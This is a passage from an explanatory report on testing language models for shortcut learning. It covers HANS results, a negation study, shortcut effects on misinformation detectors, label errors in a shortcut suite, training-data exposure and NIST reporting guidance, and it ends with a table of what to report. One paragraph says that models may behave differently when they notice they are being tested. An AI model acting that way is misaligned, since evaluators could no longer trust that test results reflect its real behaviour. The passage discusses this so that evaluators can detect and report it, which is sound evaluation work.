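Shortcut Suite appears to have no published results for models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use HANS, but mostly to test training methods. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports accuracy separately for HANS's two labels and treats accuracy on the non-entailed items as the key measure of robustness. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) tested whether diagrams of a sentence's meaning help models with NLI. Its ordinary fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS items, which limits their accuracy to about 55%. It also ran HANS on GPT-4o, which Honda and Oka measured at 88%.

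Narrower tests show that newer models still have such weaknesses. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that open-weight models often ignore negation, for example by completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". When the researchers switched off some of the models' attention modules, which pass information between words, the models largely went back to preferring the right answer. This result is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy because it locates the mechanism that produces the wrong answer.

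*Truth over Tricks* (2025) tested misinformation detectors for several types of shortcut. A sentiment shortcut lowered one detector's score from 86.2 to 6.9 and another's only from 97.7 to 90.9, while style shortcuts lowered some scores and raised others. These results and those from Li and colleagues' car-wash pairs show that particular weaknesses persist, but the two studies use different tasks and models, so their results can't be combined into a ranking.

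Anyone who runs the original Shortcut Suite on a strong current model should first repair its labels. Because of the false clause about history, a model that reasoned perfectly would score only about 89% to 94% on the negation set, and a weaker model could score higher by giving wrong answers that match the errors in the labels.

Developers may also have trained newer models on the published items. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the items private and running every model itself. NIST is trying this for AI models more generally. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST planned to begin testing voluntarily submitted models on withheld data in summer 2026. The first phase has few tasks, and NIST has cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the early results.

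### What to report

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest thing to an official standard for reporting. It is voluntary and covers automated benchmark tests from choosing objectives to publishing results. As far as public documents show, it is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public version from January 30 to March 31, 2026, and the NAAIMES guidance from July still links to that version.

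The draft says evaluators should consider publishing results for each item as well as averages. For a shortcut suite, this should be a requirement. With item-level results, anyone can run a paired test, change the weights or remove a faulty item without paying to run the models again. If Yuan and colleagues had published theirs, a reader could drop the items with that false clause and recalculate the negation scores in minutes. For private items, a builder can publish an identifier, the template and whether each model answered correctly, while keeping the text secret.

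NAAIMES also recommends reporting when a model remarks that it is being tested, because models may behave differently when they notice this. Shortcut suites can give the test away because they include text that people rarely write, such as sentences ending with "and green is not red".

| Part of the report | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | the models, shortcut types and conditions it covers, and when it was written down |
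| Items | number per type, label and template for each model, and whether all models had the same ones |
| Labels | how people checked them, and the estimated error rate |
| Conditions | common or tuned prompts, tuning effort, token limits, cost and date, and the settings listed under "Choosing prompt settings and wordings" |
| Scores | accuracy by label, shortcut gaps and the two scores behind each gap |
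| Uncertainty | margins of error, and whether they cover the fixed items, similar items or new templates |
| Comparisons | paired tests, how many there were, the correction used, and which were planned |
| Ranking | the weights, the checks on them, and which models remain unranked |
| Failures | unreadable, refused or cut-off answers, and remarks about being tested |
| Exposure | which items were public, and since when |
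| Data | one row per response, with item, template, version, wording, run, correct label, cue's label and answer |
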